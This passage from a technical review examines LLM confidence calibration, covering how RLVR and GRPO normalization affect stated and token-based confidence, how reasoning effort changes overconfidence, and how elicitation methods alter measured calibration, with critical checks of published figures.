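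*Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after solving a problem. The later figure was often better, as Yoon and colleagues' experiment with shortened reasoning would suggest. But that experiment covered only trivia, and on logic problems Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was worse after solving. Its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

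## The case that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident

Researchers who think reinforcement learning harms calibration often measure a model's confidence, train it with RLVR and measure again. This avoids the main weakness of comparing models like R1-Distill and Qwen2.5, which differ in much more than the reward.

In the best-known of these experiments, confidence rises to nearly 100% during training, whether or not the answers are right. But some researchers measured token-based confidence, while others measured the confidence the model stated. Most of the models were also already overconfident when training began.

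### What a correctness reward does to stated confidence

Suppose a model produces the same wrong answer twice by the same reasoning, with a stated confidence of 55% the first time and 95% the second. Both responses get a reward of 0, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. If the answer were right, both would get 1. In neither case does the reward favor the more accurate confidence. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that nothing in this reward lowers the confidence of a wrong answer. The reward doesn't directly raise confidence either. When Damani and colleagues and Ma and colleagues trained models with a plain correctness reward, those models never had to state a confidence during training, so any change in their stated confidence was a side effect.

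The reward does discourage declining to answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, reports that refusal rates often collapse after RLVR and that models with stronger RLVR training attempt far more questions. This behavior is overconfident, but a model that attempts every question could still say, when asked, that it is only 10% sure of its answer.

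### The concentration argument

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the training objective itself. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to a complete response $y$ to the question $x$, and let $\mathcal{Y}^{+}$ be the set of correct responses. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the total probability of the correct responses:

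$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^{+}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities a model gives its possible responses, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one response has probability 1 and all others have 0. A developer can counter this by adding an entropy term, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many responses. Ma and colleagues say that without one, any optimal solution puts all the probability on a single correct response.

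They then extend the argument to new questions. A model's probabilities change smoothly as the question changes, so a model that is certain on a training question will be almost as certain on similar ones. But a small change in the question can be enough to make the model's answer wrong, so it will be nearly certain of some wrong answers.

The claim about optimal solutions is too strong, because the objective allows a model to concentrate probability on one correct response but doesn't require it. If three responses are correct, giving each a probability of one third makes $J$ equal to 1, and so does giving one of them all the probability. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that any distribution over correct responses does equally well, and they limit the claim there to solutions at the corners, where one response has all the probability. Even a math problem with only one right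 answer has a huge number of correct responses, since people can word a solution in many ways.

There is a better argument for concentration, which looks at how training gets to an optimum. Treat each response as a separate option with its own score, and suppose the model turns these scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function. The gradient for the score of response $i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(R_i - J)$$

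where $\eta_i$ is the score, $\pi_i$ the probability and $R_i$ the reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use the same formula for the confidence figures a model can state. Suppose there are two correct responses, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, so $J$ is 0.4. Their gradients are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Training makes both more likely, but the response that was already more common gains more and its lead grows. This fits a remark in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) that maximizing expected reward can, in practice, leave much of the probability on single outputs.

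If training concentrates a model's probability on fewer responses, its token-based confidence should rise and repeated samples should agree more often. This doesn't determine its verbalized confidence, because even a model that always writes the same response to a question might end it by saying it is about 60% sure.

### Confidence during GRPO training

Ma and colleagues' training curve shows the predicted rise. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on a collection of math problems called DeepScaleR, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. They report testing it on AIME 2024 with eight samples per question. Average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. PCE, their measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

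This is token-based confidence, since the PCE figures are identical to the token-based averages in the paper's main results. Those averages cover five sets of math problems, so the PCE curve apparently does too, although the description mentions only AIME 2024. In the same results, the PCE of verbalized confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but such a product could hardly be as high as 0.88. If every token in a 500-token response had a probability of 0.99, the product would be less than 0.01. The plotted figure is presumably an average per token, which depends heavily on how predictable the wording is. The curve is therefore good evidence that the model's writing became less varied, as the concentration argument suggests, but weaker evidence that the model became surer of its answers.

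The rise in PCE is harder to interpret. For the trained model, the main results list a token-based PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. Under the published definition, PCE cannot exceed ECE, because it is ECE with some bins left out. Ma and colleagues must have calculated PCE differently, perhaps by averaging only over the answers in overconfident bins. So token-based confidence clearly rose, but it is less clear that overconfidence did.

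### A base model before and after RLVR

Damani and colleagues provide more direct evidence about models' stated confidence. They trained one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large collection of math problems. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers kept both of the paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, one in another third, and neither in the rest. The model therefore often lacked information it needed, so its confidence should have varied from question to question.

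| Training data | Tested on | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Six other datasets | Base | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| | | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Big-Math | Three math datasets | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| | | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
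| | Five other datasets | Base | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| | | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The strongest evidence comes from datasets other than HotpotQA, which was used for training. Average accuracy on these datasets hardly changed after training, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On the science questions of GPQA, accuracy was 39.5% both before and after, and ECE rose from 0.51 to 0.60. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the base model got 88.6% right with an ECE of 0.00. The RLVR model got slightly more right, but its ECE was 0.09. The rise on MATH-500, from 0.49 to 0.61, is weaker evidence because accuracy also fell by 8 points.

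On HotpotQA itself, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose by 23 points, but the RLVR model's confidence had become useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE of 0.37, Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are the scores of a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence.

The base model's confidence wasn't much better. Its accuracy and ECE imply an average stated confidence of no more than about 93%, and its AUROC was only 0.54. Asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the base model named the wrong scientist with 95% confidence, and the RLVR model named a different wrong scientist with 100% confidence.

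A more serious problem is that the researchers asked the two models for their confidence differently. They told the base model to analyze its confidence while reasoning and give a number with its answer. They told the RLVR model only to reason and answer, then added an unfinished sentence about its confidence for it to complete with a number. When they instead had the RLVR model analyze its uncertainty first, its ECE on the six other datasets was 0.39, close to the base model's 0.40. Those instructions were more detailed than the base model's, so this comparison may favor the RLVR model. Still, the difference in prompting could account for much of the rise from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model remained poorly calibrated even with the new instructions, with an ECE of 0.34.

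The increase in ECE was also small or absent in the other two models that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's ECE was 0.48 before and after training, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.28 to 0.29. Both models became about 3 points more accurate, which should have lowered ECE, so their confidence probably rose a little. But Qwen3-8B's AUROC improved from 0.59 to 0.62.

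The RLVR version of Qwen2.5-7B is also an unusual reasoning model, since its responses averaged only 92 tokens on HotpotQA. Given a question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with the relevant paragraphs removed, the base model wrote that the paragraphs didn't give his nationality, guessed Italian and stated 80% confidence. The RLVR model simply wrote that he was American. (He was a Lithuanian-born Frenchman.) Its reasoning contained none of the hedges and alternatives that kept R1-Distill's confidence realistic in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. Damani and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the view that long reasoning helps. It shows that a model trained with a correctness reward can become more accurate without learning to reason about whether its answers might be wrong.

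### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RLVR

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on tasks where the model chooses from a fixed list. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA) and classifying prompts as safe or unsafe (OpenAI Moderation and XSTest). The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA or OpenAI Moderation, then used OpenBookQA and XSTest, respectively, to test how well the training carried over.

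Confidence here is the probability of the decision token, which gives the final choice (such as the letter B or the word "unsafe"). The table shows averages over the three model sizes.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Original ECE | Fine-tuned accuracy | Fine-tuned ECE | GRPO accuracy | GRPO ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (used in training) | 75.0% | 0.23 | 76.3% | 0.07 | 79.8% | 0.19 |
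| OpenBookQA | 86.3% | 0.12 | 86.9% | 0.05 | 91.1% | 0.08 |
| OpenAI Moderation (used in training) | 79.4% | 0.19 | 86.5% | 0.04 | 88.5% | 0.11 |
| XSTest | 79.8% | 0.19 | 83.0% | 0.09 | 84.6% | 0.15 |

Yaldiz and colleagues found that GRPO usually produced the most accurate models, but supervised fine-tuning produced better-calibrated ones than GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. ECE was still lower after GRPO than before it in all 12, mostly because, as the researchers say, the models got more answers right while their confidence stayed near 100%. These results support the claim that RLVR leaves models overconfident, but not the stronger claim in the abstract that it "produces extremely overconfident models".

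Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per training question from the original models to find out why RLVR didn't help. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of these responses gave the decision token a probability above 0.99. They conclude that RLVR can't improve calibration because there are almost no well-calibrated responses for it to reinforce. But a correctness reward wouldn't favor such responses even if they were common, because a correct choice with a probability of 0.7 earns the same reward as one with a probability of 0.99.

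In their next, more informative experiment, they took questions that the model had answered with near-certainty and replaced its reasoning on each with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. If the decision token reflected the model's own judgment of the question, the conflict should have lowered the token's probability. Instead, in 92% to 100% of cases, the model switched to the choice the substituted reasoning supported, and still gave that choice a probability close to 1.

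The decision token copies a conclusion that the reasoning has already reached. Its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to one option, so it can be high even when that option is wrong. This could also explain the inflated answer-token probabilities that Damani and colleagues found on HotpotQA.

This also affects the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models learned to give the decision token without reasoning first. Their probabilities could still reflect uncertainty about the question, whereas the GRPO models gave theirs after their reasoning had reached an answer. The gap in ECE therefore combines the effect of the training method with the effect of reasoning before answering, and the experiment can't separate the two. The study also didn't test how confident the models would say they were if asked.

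### Overconfidence before training

Stated confidence is also often very high before these experiments begin. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each DeepScaleR question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

Fan and colleagues measured this concentration with a count of effective levels:

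$$\text{effective levels} = \frac{1}{\sum_v p_v^2}$$

where $p_v$ is the share of responses that state the value $v$. A model that used ten values equally often would have ten effective levels. One that said 95% nine times out of ten and 90% otherwise would have only 1.2. They found that confidence had already collapsed onto a few values before their own training, and after GRPO the count was still in single digits.

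A model whose stated confidence is already 95% on almost every answer has little room to become more confident, so a small change after RLVR doesn't show that the training is harmless. These starting points also don't show what a model is like before any reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B, for example, comes with a thinking mode that users can turn on and off, so its developer had already trained it to reason, and some of its overconfidence may come from that training. Damani and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was also highly overconfident before RLVR.

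### GRPO's normalization as a separate cause

The training algorithm can also create overconfidence, even when the reward favors honest probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* by training models to predict partly random events. Their reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule.

The first experiment used a very small artificial model that had to learn the true probabilities of 20 kinds of event and could state any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. After training with GRPO, the model stated 1% for every event with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every event with a true probability above 50%. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.005 or less when it was trained with PPO or with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

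The same thing happened when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with ordinary GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The cause is that GRPO divides by a different standard deviation depending on what happens. If $p$ is the true probability of the event and $\hat{p}$ the model's prediction, the expected advantage is approximately

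$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\bigl(r(\hat{p},1)-\mu_1\bigr) + \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\bigl(r(\hat{p},0)-\mu_0\bigr)$$

where $r(\hat{p},1)$ is the reward if the event happens and $r(\hat{p},0)$ the reward if it doesn't. The means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ describe the group's rewards in those two cases.

Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and a group contains the predictions 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it doesn't, they are −1.20, −1.61 and −2.30, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected advantages of the three predictions are −0.002, +0.023 and −0.021, so training favors 0.8, as it should. With the division, they become −0.78, +0.08 and +0.70, and training favors 0.9, because dividing by the larger standard deviation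 shrinks the penalty for being confident and wrong. The imbalance grows as the predictions become more extreme.

*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast real events, qualifies this result. It finds that dividing by the standard deviation can also spread a forecast's probability more evenly across outcomes, or move probability from one outcome to another, depending on how the rewards vary.

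Bereket and Leskovec's experiment rewarded the probabilities themselves, whereas ordinary RLVR rewards only correct answers. Their result is therefore mainly a warning for developers who use GRPO to train calibration directly, although both Ma and colleagues and Fan and colleagues cite it as evidence that RLVR makes models overconfident. It also can't explain why Damani and colleagues' RLVR model consistently stated confidence between 85% and 100%, because their version of GRPO left out the division by the standard deviation of rewards that caused the overconfidence in Bereket and Leskovec's experiment.

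## Whether longer thinking helps or hurts

Many commercial models let users change how long the model thinks, through either a reasoning effort setting (low, medium or high, for example) or a thinking budget, which limits the number of tokens the model writes before its answer. Comparing one model at several settings separates the effect of thinking time from that of training, because the weights stay the same.

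Some thinking seems better for calibration than none. Yoon and colleagues found this when comparing Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes, and they also found that calibration usually improved over the course of a reasoning model's chain of thought. The results are less favorable when a reasoning model is given more time to think. Extra thinking tends to improve calibration when it leads to more correct answers, but models often become more confident even when it doesn't.

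### Three levels of effort

Mei and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort, the three settings OpenAI's interface offers. For Claude, they set thinking budgets by estimating how many tokens each setting corresponds to. The models answered questions from five datasets, including GPQA, StrategyQA (questions that require several unstated steps) and SimpleQA (short factual questions selected because GPT-4 had got them wrong at least once).

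Averaged over the two models and all the datasets, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. Neither changed much on StrategyQA. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. The abstract mentions only the unfavorable result, that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning".

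Confidence probably rose on GPQA too. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. If confidence had not changed, the 10.8-point gain in accuracy would have lowered ECE by 10.8 points. ECE fell by only about half that, which implies that average confidence rose by about 5 points. A model that gets more answers right should be more confident, so this rise was justified, unlike most of the rise on SimpleQA.

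More effort also made the models break the required answer format more often, particularly on science questions with long equations. The scored answers at each effort level may therefore cover slightly different sets of questions.

In *GIM* (2026), going from medium to high thinking effort raised newer models' ability scores by 0.26 in logic and 0.22 in quantitative reasoning, but by only 0.12 or 0.13 in world knowledge. If calibration still improves only where accuracy does, these gains suggest that the highest settings will help calibration most in logic and mathematics and least on factual questions.

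### Questions the models never got right

Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions that the models got wrong at all three effort levels. ECE on these questions rose from low to high effort, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. The researchers conclude that deeper reasoning reinforces a model's mistaken line of thought.

Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so ECE equals average confidence and rises whenever confidence does. This can happen even when a model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right at low effort and gives every answer 50% confidence. At high effort it gets those 50 and another 20 right, and gives every answer 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated across all 100 questions at both levels, but on the 30 it gets wrong at both levels, its ECE rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

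The result shows that extra thinking did not make the models doubt these wrong answers more. Whether it made confidence less useful overall depends on how confidence changed for answers that were right at every level of thinking. If it rose more for those, the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The innocent explanation is hard to apply to SimpleQA, where accuracy barely improved.

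o3-mini became less overconfident when a fresh copy of the model looked for flaws in its finished reasoning, so more thinking doesn't have to raise the model's confidence.

### More attempts at factual questions

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) provide similar evidence in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, though they didn't ask models for their confidence. They gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions without access to search, and told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". An answer under these instructions is an implicit claim to be sure.

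For most models, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed. Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort.

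Most of the extra answers were therefore wrong, so the models were not justified in answering more often. This fits Mei and colleagues' results on SimpleQA, and o3-mini did badly in both studies. Claude models changed less in both, although Zhao and colleagues did not tell Claude Sonnet 4 to decline when unsure, because it declined more than 80% of the questions when given that instruction.

Two models, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, gave fewer wrong answers when they thought longer, mainly because they declined more questions. On SimpleQA, about nine in ten of the wrong answers that longer thinking eliminated became "I don't know".

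Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of progress with an argument from information theory. Some facts, such as a particular person's birthday, can't be inferred from the question. If the model's weights don't contain the fact, further computation by the same model won't supply it. This limits accuracy but not calibration, because a model could use the extra computation to detect that it lacks the fact.

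In their main example, gpt-oss-20b does the opposite. At low effort it considers a few possibilities and declines to answer. At high effort it suggests that an event happened "maybe in 2005", invents supporting details and ends up "fairly sure" of the year, which is wrong. The researchers call this confirmation bias. They also report that on SimpleQA the eventual wrong answer first appears 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the percentage would fall in a longer chain even if the answer first appeared at the same token.

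### Predicting how confident experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the thinking budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash over a much wider range, from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They used 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, in which experts label many findings with a level of confidence. The model saw each statement without its label and had to predict whether the experts had chosen low, medium, high or very high confidence.

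The researchers scored the labels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the experts'. The model overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. In a second test, the model predicted how the International Agency for Research on Cancer had rated the evidence that substances and exposures cause cancer. Its overestimate grew from 15.6% without thinking to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

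In Lacombe and colleagues' study, the model predicted experts' confidence in a statement, not its own chance of being right, though the paper's title calls this confidence calibration. The model could answer "low" while nearly certain that the IPCC had given the statement low confidence. The researchers did not ask how sure the model was of each label, so the study can't show whether longer thinking made it overconfident in its answers.

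It does suggest that thinking led the model to overrate scientific evidence, possibly because reasoning about a plausible statement mostly produces arguments for it. R1-Distill's confidence rose similarly when Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives from its reasoning.

However, the overestimates grew at very small budgets. Zhao and colleagues, who tested budgets as low as 256 tokens, found that Gemini 2.5 models often can't finish their reasoning when the budget is low. The result at 384 tokens may therefore be due more to interrupted reasoning than to long reasoning.

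The model's accuracy at predicting the IPCC labels didn't decline steadily either. It was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The early gain was only 10 of 300 statements and could easily be chance, though the later drop of 28 statements is harder to dismiss. On the cancer ratings, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to think, and was 62.2% at the largest budget.

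Lacombe and colleagues got by far their best results by letting the models search the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and the researchers conclude that access to information may matter more than reasoning. But the test statements came from published reports, which print the confidence label in parentheses after each statement. A search for a statement can therefore turn up its label, and the researchers don't describe any step to keep the reports out of the search results.

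The model probably just found the answer in many cases. A small classifier trained on thousands of other labeled statements reached only 53.7% accuracy, so accuracy near 90% seems very hard to achieve from the statements alone. Repeating the test with the IPCC reports blocked would show how much of the gain came from finding relevant evidence.

### Forcing a model to continue

An effort setting only encourages a model to think for longer, but researchers can force it to by adding the word "Wait" whenever it is about to stop. Yoon and colleagues did this on trivia questions from NonambigQA and found that it didn't reliably improve the Brier score. They suggest that the quality of slow thinking matters more than the quantity.

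This doesn't necessarily conflict with their finding that calibration improves as a chain of thought goes on, because in that experiment the model chose to write all of the reasoning. Once a model has considered the obvious alternatives to a trivia answer, it may have little left to check, and forcing it to continue may not produce anything useful.

Longer thinking can even reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) used the same method with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, further thinking changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and on easier problems this began at smaller budgets. The experiment didn't measure confidence, but if a model's accuracy falls and its confidence doesn't, it becomes more overconfident.

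Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism that could make a model overconfident as it reasons. In their account, the model settles on a hypothesis in the first few steps, and each later step builds on the earlier ones. The reasoning becomes more consistent with the hypothesis and confidence grows, but whether the answer is correct depends only on the initial choice.

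Suppose the initial choice is right 70% of the time, and the model's confidence rises from 60% to 90% as it thinks. The model is underconfident by 10 points at first, well calibrated when its confidence reaches 70%, and overconfident by 20 points at the end. Calibration error therefore falls and then rises. This argument depends on the model never changing its mind, but Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models sometimes do. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, the behaviors that mattered most to calibration were considering alternatives and backtracking.

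Hiremath and Hiremath's own experiment provides almost no support for the theory. They varied the token budget only for Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, on 47 trick questions. Its ECE fell from 0.104 at about 128 tokens to 0.050 at 512 and 0.015 at 2,048, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests.

The reported average confidence also exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. This can't be true if ECE was 0.015, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Either at least one of the figures is wrong, or the two come from different sets of answers.

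### How long models choose to think

Even at a fixed setting, a model writes much more about some questions than others. Zeng and colleagues compared short and long chains of thought on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA. Accuracy was lower for longer chains, and so was stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. ECE showed no clear trend up to 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, it rose modestly in the smaller models but not in R1, probably because R1's confidence fell more sharply.

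The models chose these lengths themselves, and harder questions lead to both longer thinking and more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't show that longer thinking causes mistakes. It is compatible with Mei and colleagues' results, because a model can be less confident on questions it finds hard and still become more confident in its answer to any one of them when it has more time.

Zeng and colleagues' result is mildly encouraging for calibration. In chains of up to 10,000 tokens, confidence seems to have fallen about as much as accuracy, so the models were at least partly responding to the difficulty of the questions.

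### Newer models

The cleanest recent comparison is in *ConfidenceBench*, which ran GPT-5 three times at each of three effort settings. The table gives the average and standard deviation across the three runs.

| GPT-5 effort | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.9% ± 1.7 | 0.078 ± 0.027 | 0.141 ± 0.016 |
| Standard | 76.6% ± 2.2 | 0.067 ± 0.010 | 0.117 ± 0.006 |
| High | 75.8% ± 0.5 | 0.076 ± 0.019 | 0.121 ± 0.010 |

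Raising effort from standard to high made no clear difference, since the changes were smaller than the spread between runs. Low effort looks worse on the Brier score, and the 1.7-point difference in accuracy is too small to fully explain that. But there were only 200 questions, and a quarter of them were about things the model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. The study had five models forecast 300 real events. GPT-5.2 at its extra-high setting had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395, against 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. However, the study didn't run GPT-5.2 at any other setting, so the gap could come from any difference between the two models.

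The estimate of nearly 40 points of overconfidence is also doubtful. GPT-5.2 had to answer yes or no and then give the probability of "yes". Its accuracy and F1 score imply that it answered "no" about 230 times, yet it gave a probability below 50% only once. It was evidently stating its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. If so, its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 65%, so it was overconfident by about 15 points.

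Two studies from April 2026 asked models for ranges instead of single answers. A model is overconfident if the ranges it gives as 90% likely to contain the true value do so only 70% of the time. *QuantSightBench* (2026) found that more reasoning effort generally made forecast ranges narrower and better calibrated, though the gain was modest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and minimal for GPT-5.1. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that more effort also narrowed the ranges, but they contained the true value about as often as before. This suggests that the estimates improved slightly and the models' confidence rose to match, so they remained as overconfident as before.

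*Beyond Calibration* found that, in a sample of 200 wrong answers from several models, confidence was generally lower after solving the problem than before. Working through a problem can therefore lower a model's confidence in a wrong answer. In contrast, Mei and colleagues found that raising the effort of models that were already reasoning increased their confidence on the questions that o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet always missed.

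## How the way of asking changes the confidence measured

Measured confidence can change even when the model, the question and the amount of thinking stay the same. Rewording the request usually makes little difference for reasoning models. Asking again after the answer, or using the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead, can make a large difference, sometimes enough to reverse a comparison between two models.

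### Five ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number with its answer. One of Mei and colleagues' prompts reads "Provide an answer and the confidence in your answer between 0 and 100." The model reasons, writes an answer and a number, and a program extracts the number. The program can extract the wrong one. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) asks for a line of the form "Confidence: [0-100]%" after the reasoning. If the line is missing, its program takes the last percentage in the answer, which might be a concentration if the question is about chemistry.

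With verbal bins, the model chooses from a list of phrases, each standing for a range of probabilities. A prompt might read: "Answer the question, then say how likely you are to be right: almost no chance, unlikely, about even, likely or almost certain." The researcher converts the chosen phrase to the midpoint of its range, so "almost certain" might become 95%. The format can affect the conclusion. In Yoon and colleagues' study, R1-Distill's advantage over Qwen2.5 nearly vanished when the models could write any probability.

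A third method is to ask the model for several candidate answers and a probability for each. Mei and colleagues' prompt begins "Give K = 5 best guesses and your confidence in each guess", then requests a final answer and a confidence in that answer. If only one candidate can be right, the probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, so listing a plausible alternative should lower the model's stated confidence in its top answer.

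Researchers can also ask only for an answer first, then ask for the model's confidence in a second turn. In Zeng and colleagues' version, the second prompt contains the problem and the solution and begins "Reflect on the following problem and solution, and provide a final confidence score". The model can reason again before it gives the score.

The last method uses a fresh copy of the model as a reviewer. The researcher gives it the question, the reasoning and the answer, and asks how likely the answer is to be right. In their stricter prompts, Mei and colleagues tell the reviewer to "identify the flaws in the reasoning trace from the first model". The reviewer isn't allowed to change the answer, so its estimate always refers to the original one. This is partly because models tend to waver between options when they are unsure.

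### Asking in a second turn

Zeng and colleagues compared three of these prompts on eight models and six benchmarks. Two had the model state its confidence with its answer, one as a percentage and the other as a probability between 0 and 1. Switching between them changed ECE by only 0.02 on average, in no consistent direction. The third had the model state its confidence in a second turn, and its effects were much larger.

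| Model | AIME ECE, with answer | AIME ECE, second turn | SimpleQA ECE, with answer | SimpleQA ECE, second turn | FreshQA ECE, with answer | FreshQA ECE, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.760 | 0.422 | 0.625 | 0.515 | 0.436 | 0.287 |
| R1-Distill-14B (reasoning) | 0.342 | 0.223 | 0.719 | 0.738 | 0.523 | 0.477 |
| DeepCoder-14B (reasoning) | 0.222 | 0.244 | 0.705 | 0.734 | 0.514 | 0.465 |
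| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.752 | 0.289 | 0.623 | 0.506 | 0.438 | 0.389 |
| R1-Distill-32B (reasoning) | 0.240 | 0.193 | 0.702 | 0.725 | 0.483 | 0.439 |
| Skywork-32B (reasoning) | 0.183 | 0.076 | 0.624 | 0.656 | 0.442 | 0.370 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.570 | 0.502 | 0.515 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.338 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.136 | 0.167 | 0.324 | 0.551 | 0.301 | 0.324 |

On SimpleQA, asking for confidence in a second turn worsened calibration for all five reasoning models and improved it for all three ordinary models. R1 changed the most, with its ECE rising from 0.324 to 0.551. Because R1 gets about 30% of these questions right, those values correspond to an average confidence of roughly 62% and 85%. R1 was much better calibrated than V3 when they gave their confidence with the answer, but worse when they gave it afterward.

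On FreshQA, which includes questions that rest on a false premise, the second turn instead helped every model except R1. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the false premises or the difficulty of the questions may explain why the two factual benchmarks differ. A second reading might make a false premise easier to spot, but that wouldn't explain why R1 got worse. The models could also decline to answer, and ECE covers only the questions they attempted, so it may cover somewhat different questions for each prompt.

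The AIME results weaken part of the case that reasoning improves calibration. When Qwen2.5-32B was asked for its confidence in a second turn, its average confidence fell from about 85% to below 40%, assuming similar accuracy, and its gap in ECE to R1-Distill-32B shrank from 0.51 to 0.10. Much of the apparent benefit of distillation on these problems therefore came from asking the ordinary model for its confidence before it had reviewed its solution.

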